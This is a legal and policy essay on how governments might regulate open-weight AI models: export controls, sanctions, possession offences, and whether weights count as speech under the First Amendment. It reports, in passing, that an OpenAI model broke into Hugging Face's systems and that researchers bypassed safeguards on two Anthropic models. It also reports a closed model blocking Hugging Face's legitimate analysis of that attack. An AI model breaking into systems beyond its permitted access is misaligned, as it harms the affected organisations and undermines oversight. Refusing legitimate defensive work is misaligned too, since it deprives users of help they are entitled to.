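A state can also regulate companies that offer a model to the public, wherever they got the model. China already requires developers, foreign or Chinese, to submit a model to the Cyberspace Administration of China and show that it meets the country's content rules before offering it to the public. A company that has the weights still needs permission to sell a service based on them. The rules do not apply to a company that uses a model only internally.

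Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes a similar safety condition for the United States. Every sufficiently capable model, American or Chinese, would have to pass tests for cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of human control before companies could put it on the market. Regulators could withdraw it later if testing revealed a new flaw. The US standards agency NIST has already done a preliminary analysis of Kimi K3, so testing a model with public weights does not require the developer's cooperation. But a regulator could withdraw only the commercial service, not the copies people had downloaded.

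The US debate has focused instead on adding Chinese developers to the Entity List. An interagency committee approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies for listing in 2025. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration had still not listed them by June 2026 because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing. Kimi K3 revived the idea in July. Officials considered listing Moonshot, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table".

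Axios described a listing as effectively cutting off American access without a licence, while Just Security found it puzzling to impose export controls on imports. The Megaspeed rule supports Just Security's reading, because it requires a licence for sending the listed companies goods, software or technology, not for receiving anything from them. A listing would make it harder for Moonshot to buy American chips and might deter American companies from dealing with it, but it would not by itself forbid anyone in the United States to download Kimi K3.

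### Possession

A possession offence goes further than the other measures because it applies to someone who has never sold, hosted or used the file. The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, which ministers introduced in February 2025, included such an offence for AI tools that generate child sexual abuse images. It covered anyone who possessed, adapted, supplied or offered to supply a program or electronic file "made or adapted" to create such images or help create them. The maximum sentence was five years in prison.

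The words "made or adapted" limit the offence much as the DMCA's tests limited the ban on DeCSS. The offence covers a model that someone has retrained to produce abuse images, but not a general-purpose image model merely because somebody could misuse it. It also covers the small adaptation files that people share to change what an ordinary image model produces, since the definition is not limited to complete models.

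Police cannot find such a file by watching a website, and will mostly discover it when they search a suspect's computer for another reason. They can then bring a charge without proving that the suspect made a particular image. The offence may also deter people from sharing such models openly, which would make the models harder to find.

The same approach would be much harder to justify for an ordinary open-weight model, because millions of people have lawful reasons to own one. Almost nobody has a lawful reason to own a model built to produce abuse images, yet ministers still found it necessary in November 2025 to propose letting approved developers and child-protection groups test models for this ability.

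### Tornado Cash: sanctions on code that nobody can withdraw

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts, programs that run on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. It pools money from many people so that observers cannot easily match withdrawals to deposits. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up the power to change or delete the main contracts. In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which legally barred Americans from using it. The Treasury said that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered more than $7 billion through it.

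Intermediaries reacted within days. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, took down the project's source code, and later restored a read-only copy after the Treasury explained that Americans could still read and discuss it. Circle, which issues digital dollars, froze those held at the listed addresses. The contracts themselves never stopped working, but economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later found that the volume of money passing through Tornado Cash fell immediately and that the effect lasted.

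Six users sued the Treasury, however, and on 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The Treasury had relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President block property in which a foreign person has an interest. Judge Don Willett held that the immutable smart contracts were not property, because nobody could own them or exclude anyone else from using them. He also rejected the Treasury's argument that they were legal contracts or services. He noted that North Korean hackers could still use them despite the sanctions, and said that it was up to Congress to update the statute. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list on 21 March 2025.

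The Tornado Cash ruling removed a legal power that had been working reasonably well. It matters for AI because officials also suggested declaring an emergency under IEEPA against Chinese models after Kimi K3 appeared. Open weights differ from the Tornado Cash contracts because a developer may keep rights in them. Moonshot's licence gives it a continuing commercial interest in what large hosts do with Kimi K3, so the Treasury would have a fairly strong case for blocking its agreements with those hosts. The Treasury would have a much weaker case against an American's own copy of a model released under a permissive licence, because that licence leaves the developer with almost nothing to enforce.

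IEEPA also gives the President no authority to regulate imports of "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. It is uncertain whether the exception covers model weights, but it is one reason to take seriously Sharma's warning that a true download ban might not be lawful.

### Who escapes, who pays and where demand goes

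Small users can escape almost all of these measures, because someone who already has a model on a home computer needs no host, government contract or large data centre. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting access to a provider controls a capability or only "who can use it easily". Defenders of this view can accept the second answer, because they claim only that a state can make a file harder to use.

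Governing hosts, chips and users is less satisfactory when the people who escape control include the most dangerous ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that limits on access will not stop sophisticated actors from obtaining advanced capabilities. How much this matters depends on the harm. A government that fears its banks and hospitals will come to depend on a foreign supplier can address most of the problem by regulating those institutions. But if it fears that one group will use a model to attack a power grid, a single unregulated copy makes the attack possible.

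Companies object that they would lose tools that their foreign rivals keep. Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that restrictions would harm American start-ups while leaving Chinese models available to everyone else. Hugging Face has given an example from 2026, when an OpenAI model broke into its systems. It asked an American closed model to analyse the attack, but the model's safeguards treated the request as attempted hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then did the analysis on its own machines with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

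The usual reply is to propose regulating particular uses, or setting the same tests for every model, instead of banning models by country of origin. That would reduce the burden on local firms but not remove it, since testing takes time and some models would fail. A ban would also miss part of the danger. Anthropic, which favours chip controls and mandatory testing, argues that use by American businesses is irrelevant to its main fear, which is that authoritarian governments will use powerful AI to gain military superiority or repress people. It adds that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for the Chinese military.

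Users can also switch to models released abroad. On 13 June 2026, the day after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM 5.2, which it promoted as a model any business could download and run regardless of borders. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, called this the market's reply. One day is too short for the letter to have caused the release, but the letter did help Z.ai advertise the model. The department lifted its controls after nearly three weeks, once Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards. Michael Aaron Cody, in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), takes the reversal as evidence that such a restriction is hard to sustain while similar capabilities are available elsewhere.

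Defenders can reply that the alternative supply may not last. In *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met three leading developers to discuss options for curbing foreign access, including barring public release. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October, CNAS described Beijing's new draft export controls as a possible shift away from open weights.

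If China does restrict new open-weight releases, foreign users will have fewer new models to turn to, and US controls will be harder to avoid. But Washington does not control that decision, and the models already released would stay in circulation. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on open weights would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run its technology without depending on a foreign supplier. Each time a government cuts off a hosted model, it gives other countries another reason to want weights they can keep.

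## Whether model weights count as speech

A US court must decide whether the First Amendment covers model weights before it considers a government's reasons for restricting them. If the weights are covered, the government must justify the restriction, and publishers can draw on the cryptography rulings. Otherwise, the restriction only has to be rational, and those rulings protect little more than the papers and source code that come with a model.

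No US court had ruled on whether model weights are speech as of early December 2026. The Supreme Court has never even decided whether software is speech, as Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D*.

The nearest rulings concern what models produce or how the government treats their developers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss, on First Amendment grounds, a lawsuit against a company whose chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM). She wrote that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, reports that the parties settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

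In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's free-speech rights by labelling it a supply-chain risk. Tech Brew's *Anthropic fought the US government and won* quotes her warning that national security is no excuse to "punish and retaliate against government critics". That reasoning does not depend on whether model weights count as speech.

A third case arose from the Commerce Department's June letter about Fable and Mythos. Legion, a US company that makes software for lawyers, sued because its engineers, some of them Canadians working in Canada, lost their main development tool in the shutdown. 凤凰网科技's *被切断AI模型访问，Anthropic客户起诉美国政府* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Bloomberg, describes the claim. The tool was a hosted model, and Legion had never held its weights.

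### The case against coverage

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that model weights are mainly instructions to a machine, like object code, and that publishing them is not a way of exchanging ideas. He prints the source code of a toy model next to its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer can get no meaning from reading the weights, and a real model has billions of them. People have to run weights or analyse them with a computer to find out what they do.

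Rozenshtein argues that a published model is not speech merely because people can learn from it how it works. He takes this argument from Orin Kerr, the law professor whose bank-robbery example appears in the Third Circuit's ruling. The best way to explain a new padlock is to hand one over and let the other person take it apart, but that does not make the padlock speech. If it did, everything would be speech, because people can learn about anything by examining it.

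In a later, second essay, Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield add that no human writes model weights. They also call weights unreadable, because leading experts had needed months just to begin unpacking a medium-sized model. To decide whether conduct is expressive, the Supreme Court asks whether someone means to convey a particular message and whether viewers would probably understand it. They argue that weights meet neither condition.

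Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous models, think the First Amendment probably protects the code used to train and run a model, because engineers write it, discuss it and learn it in graduate courses. They think it probably does not protect the weights, which nobody discusses parameter by parameter. In *Securing the Weights* (2026), Trevino and Nikolich also conclude that releasing weights is conduct, but they accept that people may have a right to receive what a model produces.

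A publisher could concede that weights resemble object code and still have a case that they are speech. The Ninth Circuit majority in *Bernstein* took no position on object code, because the record contained no evidence about how people used it to express anything, although Mark and Scher write that the court refused to protect it. The Second Circuit did treat object code as speech in *Corley*, although Rozenshtein writes that courts since *Bernstein* have avoided treating it as protected expression.

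A stronger argument against coverage is that weights are further from speech than object code is. A programmer chose the steps that object code carries out, and a patient expert can recover them, whereas nobody chose the individual numbers in a weights file.

Scientific data poses a problem for the argument that model weights are not speech because people cannot read them. The raw output of a seismograph or a DNA sequencer is also unreadable, yet scientists routinely publish it. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment may protect such data, but answers that people use weights mainly to run a model, not to describe the world.

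Krause gives this answer some support. Defense Distributed had argued that information as such is speech, relying on two Supreme Court cases, one about pharmacies' records of what doctors prescribe and the other about a recording of an illegally intercepted phone call. Krause replied that in the pharmacy case the Court had objected to the state's attempt to suppress certain marketing messages. In the phone case it had considered why the recording was passed on, which was to let people know what the callers had said. On that reading, a DNA dataset sent to biologists for study has a good claim to First Amendment coverage, but the claim is much weaker for weights sent to a company that wants a chatbot.

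### The case for coverage

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, nearly reverses Mark and Scher's ranking. He treats an AI system's algorithms as instructions, which courts usually let governments regulate under intermediate scrutiny, and its weights as data. He argues that a language model's weights represent a vast collection of human writing, which is speech in the fullest sense. He therefore thinks laws restricting such models should face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly tailored rule. He limits the argument to language models and assumes that a protein-folding model would get whatever protection scientific data gets.

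Barthold bases part of his case on the choices developers make, including what data they train on. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media feeds, a majority of the Supreme Court described compiling other people's speech as expressive activity, even when a company uses algorithms to do it at huge scale. Barthold also points to the choices companies make after the first round of training, when they decide what a model should refuse and which values it should reflect. When Google's image generator drew Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024, the public blamed Google for the opinions it saw in the pictures, and Google changed the system.

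These choices are expressive, but a government can restrict a release without interfering with them. The laws in *Moody* would have overridden the platforms' decisions about which posts to carry. By contrast, a law that restricts a model because it can break into computer networks leaves the developer free to train on any texts. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating the documents in which developers set out a model's values raises First Amendment problems. That is surely right, but those documents are prose, and their protection does not automatically extend to numbers that a computer derived with their help. Barthold also concedes that the Court did not need the passage in *Moody* to decide the case.

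Paradis answers the objection that nobody can read weights by noting that nobody can read the pits on a CD or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable either, until a machine decodes them. He concedes that those technologies reproduce a faithful copy of the original and a model does not. This difference matters more than he allows, because someone who runs a model usually gets a new text that no author wrote or approved, whereas a CD plays the song that the musicians recorded.

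Barthold avoids this difficulty by starting with the reader's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Post Office held back a copy of the *Peking Review* until the addressee returned a postcard saying he wanted it. The Supreme Court ruled that even this burden violated his right to receive the magazine. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it overturned a bookseller's conviction because a shop liable for the contents of every book would stock fewer of them, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. Barthold concludes that Americans have a right to receive what a model writes, whether or not a human is the speaker, and that the government may not cut off the supply by pressuring the company.

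His paper is about outputs, so applying it to weights requires a further argument. Rozenshtein partly accepts that extension. He agrees that the government could not ban a video game just because the object code on the disc is not itself speech, and that a limit on sharing weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model. He thinks this will rarely matter, because most people use hosted models and do not need the weights.

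That reply works for someone who just wants a chatbot. It does not help a law firm that wants to run a model on its own machines to keep its clients' files in-house, or an American who wants a particular Chinese model that no local company hosts. Lamont won even though he could have received his magazine by returning a postcard. But his case involved a law that singled out foreign political propaganda, whereas a limit based on what a model can do to a computer network does not target any particular idea.

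### One release under three tests

If a developer published a technical report, the training code, the inference code and a weights file, and the government restricted all four, the developer's legal position would depend partly on which appeals court heard the case.

| Part of the release | *Junger* (Sixth Circuit, 2000) | *Corley* (Second Circuit, 2001) | Third Circuit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
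| Technical report | Covered, as ordinary prose | Covered, as ordinary prose | Covered, as ordinary prose |
| Training code, as source code | Covered | Covered when programmers share it with one another | Covered if the publisher shows that people use it to exchange ideas |
| Inference code, as source code | Covered | Covered between programmers, less certain for people who only run it | The same showing, but harder to make |
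| Weights file | Undecided, since the ruling concerned source code | Arguable, because the court accepted object code | Not covered unless the publisher shows an expressive use |

The judges in *Junger* asked whether programmers can use source code to exchange ideas. Krause criticises them for considering only whether expressive use is possible. That makes *Junger* the easiest test for the two programs to pass, whether or not anyone reads them. A publisher could try to stretch the reasoning to cover the weights, but would have trouble describing a list of numbers as a language in which programmers talk to one another.

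On Krause's reading of *Corley*, whether code counts as speech depends on who is communicating with whom. Commands to a computer are never speech. What a program conveys to an ordinary user may or may not be. Code that one programmer sends to another is speech, even as object code, if it conveys something a person can understand. A weights file could fall into all three categories, since it directs a computer, serves a customer and gives a researcher something to study. The publisher's best argument is that researchers can extract information from weights with the right tools, much as experienced programmers can from object code. The government would answer that the judges had in mind people who can read the code, and that nobody reads weights.

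The Third Circuit does not presume that code is speech, so the publisher's complaint must show that it is. Training code should qualify if the complaint describes how other engineers read, criticise and adapt it. Inference code is less certain to qualify because many people run it without looking at it, and the claim would be weaker still if the publisher released it only as object code.

For the weights, a complaint would have to be much more specific than Defense Distributed's. It should explain:

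- which files the rule restricts, and which it leaves alone;
- what is in the weights file, and how a recipient opens and analyses it;
- which researchers have studied these weights or similar ones, and what they published;
- why they could not have done the work on a hosted model;
- what the publisher meant to tell them by releasing the file.

The last item would be the hardest to supply. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model's numbers produce its behaviour, and they need the weights to do it. A letter in support of open weights, published by Microsoft (2026), lists inspection among the things that anyone can do with such a model. But Kerr's padlock analogy applies here too. A biologist can learn a great deal from a virus sample, but the laboratory that sent it has not made a statement by doing so. The publisher needs evidence that it was communicating through the file,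 not only that the recipients learned something from it.

Some releases would meet that standard. A researcher might train a tiny model to add numbers, work out the method it has learned, and publish the weights so that others can check the explanation. The weights would be evidence for a scientific claim, and their readers would have the skill to assess it. A large general-purpose model that millions of people download to write emails and computer programs is far less likely to meet the standard, even if a few hundred of them study it. Because Krause looks at the particular use that a rule burdens, a government could also weaken the publisher's case by exempting releases to researchers.

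### What a publisher gains from coverage

A publisher who convinces a court that the First Amendment covers code can still lose under intermediate scrutiny, as Corley did. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein expect safety laws on AI models to survive the same test. Their example is a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models either to rule out certain catastrophic abilities or to take precautions that an open release probably could not satisfy. They compare such a law to a ban on outdoor fires during a drought, which is valid even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies. They accept that a regulator might lose in court if it rejected every safety certificate without reading it or set standards that nobody could meet.

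Mark and Scher are less sure that courts would choose the easier test. Regulators usually test a language model by reading what it writes, for example to see whether it will explain how to make a biological weapon. A judge might decide that a rule based on such tests restricts speech because of its content, and apply strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think the government could still win, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid even training in peaceful dispute resolution for listed terrorist groups. The analogy is imperfect because that law covered help given to particular groups or in coordination with them, while someone who publishes weights is addressing the whole world.

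The reason for a restriction may therefore matter as much as what it restricts. A government that limits a model because tests show it can attack power grids has a good argument for intermediate scrutiny. One that bans a Chinese model because it repeats Communist Party positions is objecting to ideas, and *Lamont* would be a serious obstacle. A ban would be harder to defend if officials gave both reasons for it.

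The two sides are closer on national security than their labels suggest. Paradis accepts that the government sometimes survives strict scrutiny in national security cases, and he would allow laws against AI systems that give instructions for making illegal drugs. But if the First Amendment covers model weights, a publisher can make the government produce evidence that the danger is real and that the rule reduces it, whereas otherwise a plausible reason is usually enough.

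### Licences required before release

A rule that makes developers obtain permission before releasing weights may also be a prior restraint. Mark and Scher distinguish two forms. The classic form is an order forbidding a particular publication, which courts almost never allow. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost because it could not show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. In 1979 a federal judge did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government abandoned the case after a newspaper published a letter on the subject.

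Mark and Scher doubted in September 2025 that the government could meet this standard for AI research, because nobody had yet seen an AI system cause destruction. Officials can now cite more evidence, including the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI model. But an incident with one model does not prove that releasing another would cause immediate and irreparable harm.

A licensing scheme is the administrative form, and it can survive if it has four safeguards:

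- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence;
- a prompt decision;
- access to a court;
- a duty on the government to justify a refusal.

A licensing scheme for model weights might include a published list of dangerous abilities, a test with a stated pass mark for each, and a 30-day deadline for the regulator's decision. If the regulator refused a licence, it would have to prove its case to a judge. The encryption rules in *Bernstein* failed largely because they lacked such safeguards.

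The safeguards may not all be compulsory. Mark and Scher point out that the Supreme Court has relaxed them for content-neutral permit schemes, such as one for large events in Chicago's parks, though it still required adequate standards and effective court review. A licence that depends on what a model writes in a test would be unlikely to qualify for this exception.

Clear standards also go out of date. Mark and Scher estimate that an ordinary federal rule can spend seven or eight months in White House review and public comment, not counting drafting. A regulator whose tests lag that far behind the models will want discretion to fill the gaps, and courts distrust wide discretion most. The Commerce Department can skip public comment when it writes export controls, though.

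In September 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy was suing for information about the framework that the Trump White House could use in its review of advanced models (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Law360 reports that the group alleges a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (*Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). The review lacks the most basic of the four safeguards if developers really need approval under criteria they cannot see, but it may not restrain anyone if they can ignore it without consequences.

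Vagle argues that any regime for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights are speech. This is sensible because a scheme with those protections might survive if a court later finds that the First Amendment covers weights. If the court finds that it doesn't, the government will have lost some discretion and time, but developers will have gained a predictable procedure. Mark and Scher, who think weights are probably not speech, give lawmakers much the same advice.

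Even with safeguards, an agency might lack the power to require a licence. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide a question of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that only a new statute could support a general licensing scheme for models. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of the Court's rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. A publisher might therefore defeat a licence requirement without any court deciding whether weights are speech.

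### Outside the United States

Whether model weights are speech under American law matters little in other jurisdictions, and neither the European Union nor China had to settle it to regulate AI. The European Union's own guarantee of free expression allows proportionate restrictions, and its AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly. Paradis notes that the act limits how developers may distribute models that pose "systemic risks". China requires AI systems to follow "socialist core values", and its officials check training data as well as the systems' answers.

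A Chinese developer publishing from Beijing has no First Amendment rights of its own, but its American users could claim a right to receive the model, as Lamont did for a magazine from China. An American developer could claim a right to reach readers abroad, which the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion recognised.

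## Whether releasing weights counts as an export in US and Chinese law

A publisher needs a free-speech defence only if a government's export rules cover the release. Emailing a weights file to a company abroad is an export in the ordinary sense, because a copy crosses the border. It is harder to classify posting weights where anyone can download them, or letting a foreigner use a hosted model without receiving its weights.

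In 2026 the US and Chinese governments took nearly opposite approaches to publishing model weights and to letting foreigners use hosted models. US rules generally don't restrict published weights, but in June the Commerce Department treated foreigners' use of two hosted models as an export. China's draft rules of October would treat publishing a leading model's weights as an export that needs a licence, though the licence would be granted almost automatically. Foreigners could still use hosted Chinese models without a licence.

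### ECCN 4E091: a licence for closed weights

The Commerce Department's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS, 2025) took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It added Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 to the department's list of controlled items. The entry covered unpublished model weights if training had taken more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

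BIS focused on the weights because they were the hardest part of a model to replace. Other developers could often read about a model's architecture or work it out, but they would need an expensive training run to produce weights as good. A thief could also copy weights and send them anywhere instantly. The rule therefore required a licence to send them to any country. Officials would consider the destination, the model's performance and the security measures the recipient accepted. Companies based in 18 friendly places, including Canada, Japan and Taiwan, could use an exception. Another clause, reproduced in ETO's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, extended the control to some weights produced outside the United States.

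The rule placed no new limits on using closed models through apps or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. BIS wanted to control where the weights were stored, and it expected foreigners to keep using the models.

It also exempted open weights, "consistent with its general practice" of excluding published software and technology under section 734.7. BIS cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency. The report concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, and left room for restrictions later.

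The exemption oddly meant that a developer with a closed model above the threshold needed permission to send one copy to a guarded data centre in India, but not to post the same weights online for everyone, including the Chinese military. The best defence of the exemption is that publication brings benefits that a private transfer does not, such as outside research and cheaper competitors. BIS also said it was aiming only at the "starkest risks" at the frontier of AI development. That reasoning is sound while the most capable models are closed, but it weakens as open models catch up.

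BIS had to treat models derived from open ones separately. A company can download open weights, train them further on its own data and keep the result private. The new weights are unpublished, so the exclusion does not automatically cover them. BIS left lightly retrained versions uncontrolled so that a bank could adapt a large open model to its own documents and install it in a foreign branch. If a company did much more training, the regulations would treat the result as a new closed model.

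### Rescinded or only unenforced

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its enforcement officials not to enforce it. Many later accounts describe the rule as rescinded. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* does so in its title, although its text describes an instruction to enforcement officials.

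The most careful account is *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO found that the department had issued two versions of its announcement, writing on its web page that it had "announced" a rescission and in the PDF that it had "initiated" one. The department explained in January 2026 that it had only begun the process and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process was complete. In May 2026, GAO knew of no further step towards repeal and concluded that the rule was still legally in effect.

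It also concluded that the policy of not enforcing the rule was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies now had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. An exporter could be fairly confident that nobody would prosecute, but could not point to a regulation that made an unlicensed export lawful.

The department's interim rule on remote access to chips repealed ECCN 4E091 in November 2026. It is therefore accurate to call 4E091 "rescinded" now, but it was wrong to do so in the eighteen months before the repeal, when it was still a legal requirement that the government had promised not to enforce.

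The repeal changes little for open weights, which were exempt under 4E091 and are still exempt as published items. It removed the only entry that named closed weights, but a developer may still need a licence to send them to particular users, such as foreign military-intelligence services. The department relied on its power over such exports when it wrote to Anthropic.

### The letter to Anthropic

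The department's letter of 12 June 2026, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports even though no published rule requires one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it in detail. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting Fable or Mythos or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to press reports, another US company had warned officials that researchers had found a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Without those safeguards, a user could have the models search for unknown security flaws and write programs to exploit them.

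Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, so blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. The company would have had to check each user's nationality, because a Canadian engineer in Chicago connects from the same kind of network address as an American colleague.

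The department relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the approved group consisted of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained offline. The department then withdrew the controls altogether, as reported in 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a Shenzhen agency's trade digest published on 6 July.

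In less than three weeks, the government went from a complete ban to a list of approved users and then to no ban. It could adjust access this way only because Anthropic had never published the weights.

### The legal objections

Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence for an item subject to the EAR if the item might reach a military-intelligence user in a country such as China or Russia.

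Mayer Brown doubts that either covers what the department did. One difficulty is identifying the controlled item. The January 2025 rule had controlled weights, but the letter appeared to control the models themselves. The act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not specify which controlled item Fable or Mythos was necessary for.

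A more serious difficulty is that Anthropic's customers received answers, not the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software on a remote server is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still has them on its website. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access. The law firm reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. The bill is some evidence of that, but legislators also pass laws to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

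The firm also calls the letter's licence requirement for every foreigner in the world unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual reason to worry about foreign military intelligence. The government could reply that an order limited to China would be easy to evade, because a Chinese agency might work through a customer in a friendly country. That would justify checking suspicious customers, but it is a much less convincing reason to shut out Anthropic's own Canadian or British staff.

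Legion, the legal-software company whose Canadian engineers lost access to Fable 5, asked a court to cancel the order, arguing among other things that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it. That claim matters because Congress has exempted the department's export-control work from the Administrative Procedure Act, as the Ninth Circuit noted in the gun-file case. The department has since withdrawn the order, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to decide, which is how Karn's lawsuit ended. Legion can answer that the department could send another letter at any time.

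### Whether a similar letter could stop an open release

Most of these objections would not help the publisher of an open-weight model. Someone who downloads the weights receives the file itself, so the advisory opinions on remote access do not apply. BIS also showed in 2025 that it considered weights suitable for its control list.

Section 734.7 protects the publisher by excluding published weights from the EAR. The power to send a letter under section 744.22(b) covers only items subject to the EAR, so a letter sent after the release would be too late legally as well as practically.

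A letter sent the day before a release is a closer case, because the weights are still unpublished and so subject to the EAR. BIS could say that uploading them is an export of a controlled item. The developer would answer that posting the weights on a public website is publication under section 734.7, which requires no official approval. The developer has the better reading of the text, because if a pending letter could defeat the exclusion, BIS could stop any software from becoming "published" if it wrote to the owner before release.

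Giving open weights a new classification would not bring them under the regulations either, because the exclusion covers published items whatever their classification. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a holding category in the control list, to set public thresholds for dangerous models. But to require a licence for open releases, BIS would have to amend section 734.7, as it did for encryption software and printable gun files.

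### The review that leaves open weights out

The US government has also chosen not to examine open-weight models before release. On 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on the release of advanced models. Later that month, another developer showed the government its new models before release and, at the government's request, offered them first to a small group of partners. In August the administration left open-weight models out of its voluntary review.

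The exemption is hard to reconcile with the risk of an irreversible mistake. If reviewers miss a dangerous ability, a developer can still restrict a hosted model but cannot recall a published one.

There are practical arguments on the other side. Chinese developers, who publish many of the leading open models, might not take part, so the burden would fall mainly on their American competitors. Government researchers can also test an open model after its release, as they did with Kimi K3. Hospitals and banks can learn from such tests which attacks to prepare for, but the tests come too late for officials to request changes before attackers have the model.

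### The same exclusion in Wassenaar and EU law

Many other governments also exempt published files. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which the United States and some forty other countries coordinate their export control lists, excludes technology and software "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on further dissemination. The EAR uses almost the same words, and the European Union's dual-use regulation of 2021 has a matching exclusion and definition. Under both the Wassenaar and EU texts, copyright alone does not take a file out of the public domain, so a file released under an ordinary open-source licence should still qualify for the exemption. A French developer that posts its weights for everyone can therefore make much the same argument as an American one. The arrangement, which China has not joined, is not a treaty, and each member applies the lists through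 its own law.

### China's Announcement No. 48

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry published Announcement No. 48, a proposal to add 40 entries (商务部, 2026). Twenty-three concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The others concern biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November, and the revised catalogue was not yet in force as of early December.

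The draft followed the ministry's private talks with developers. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, sets out the tests for large models. The core technology of a model would be restricted if it meets any one of these:

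- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

BIS used the same compute threshold for 4E091, but applied it only to closed models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, falls below it but qualifies because it ranks in the top ten.

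The ranking test is the hardest to apply before a release, because outsiders have not yet scored the model and the developer would have to predict its rank from internal results. The ranking also depends on competitors, so a model that would have been in the top ten in March might not be by June, even if the model itself has not changed.

The draft also has rules that do not depend on size. It would ban the export of models trained on what the state classifies as "core data" and restrict the export of models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category. A small model could therefore face tighter controls than Kimi K3.

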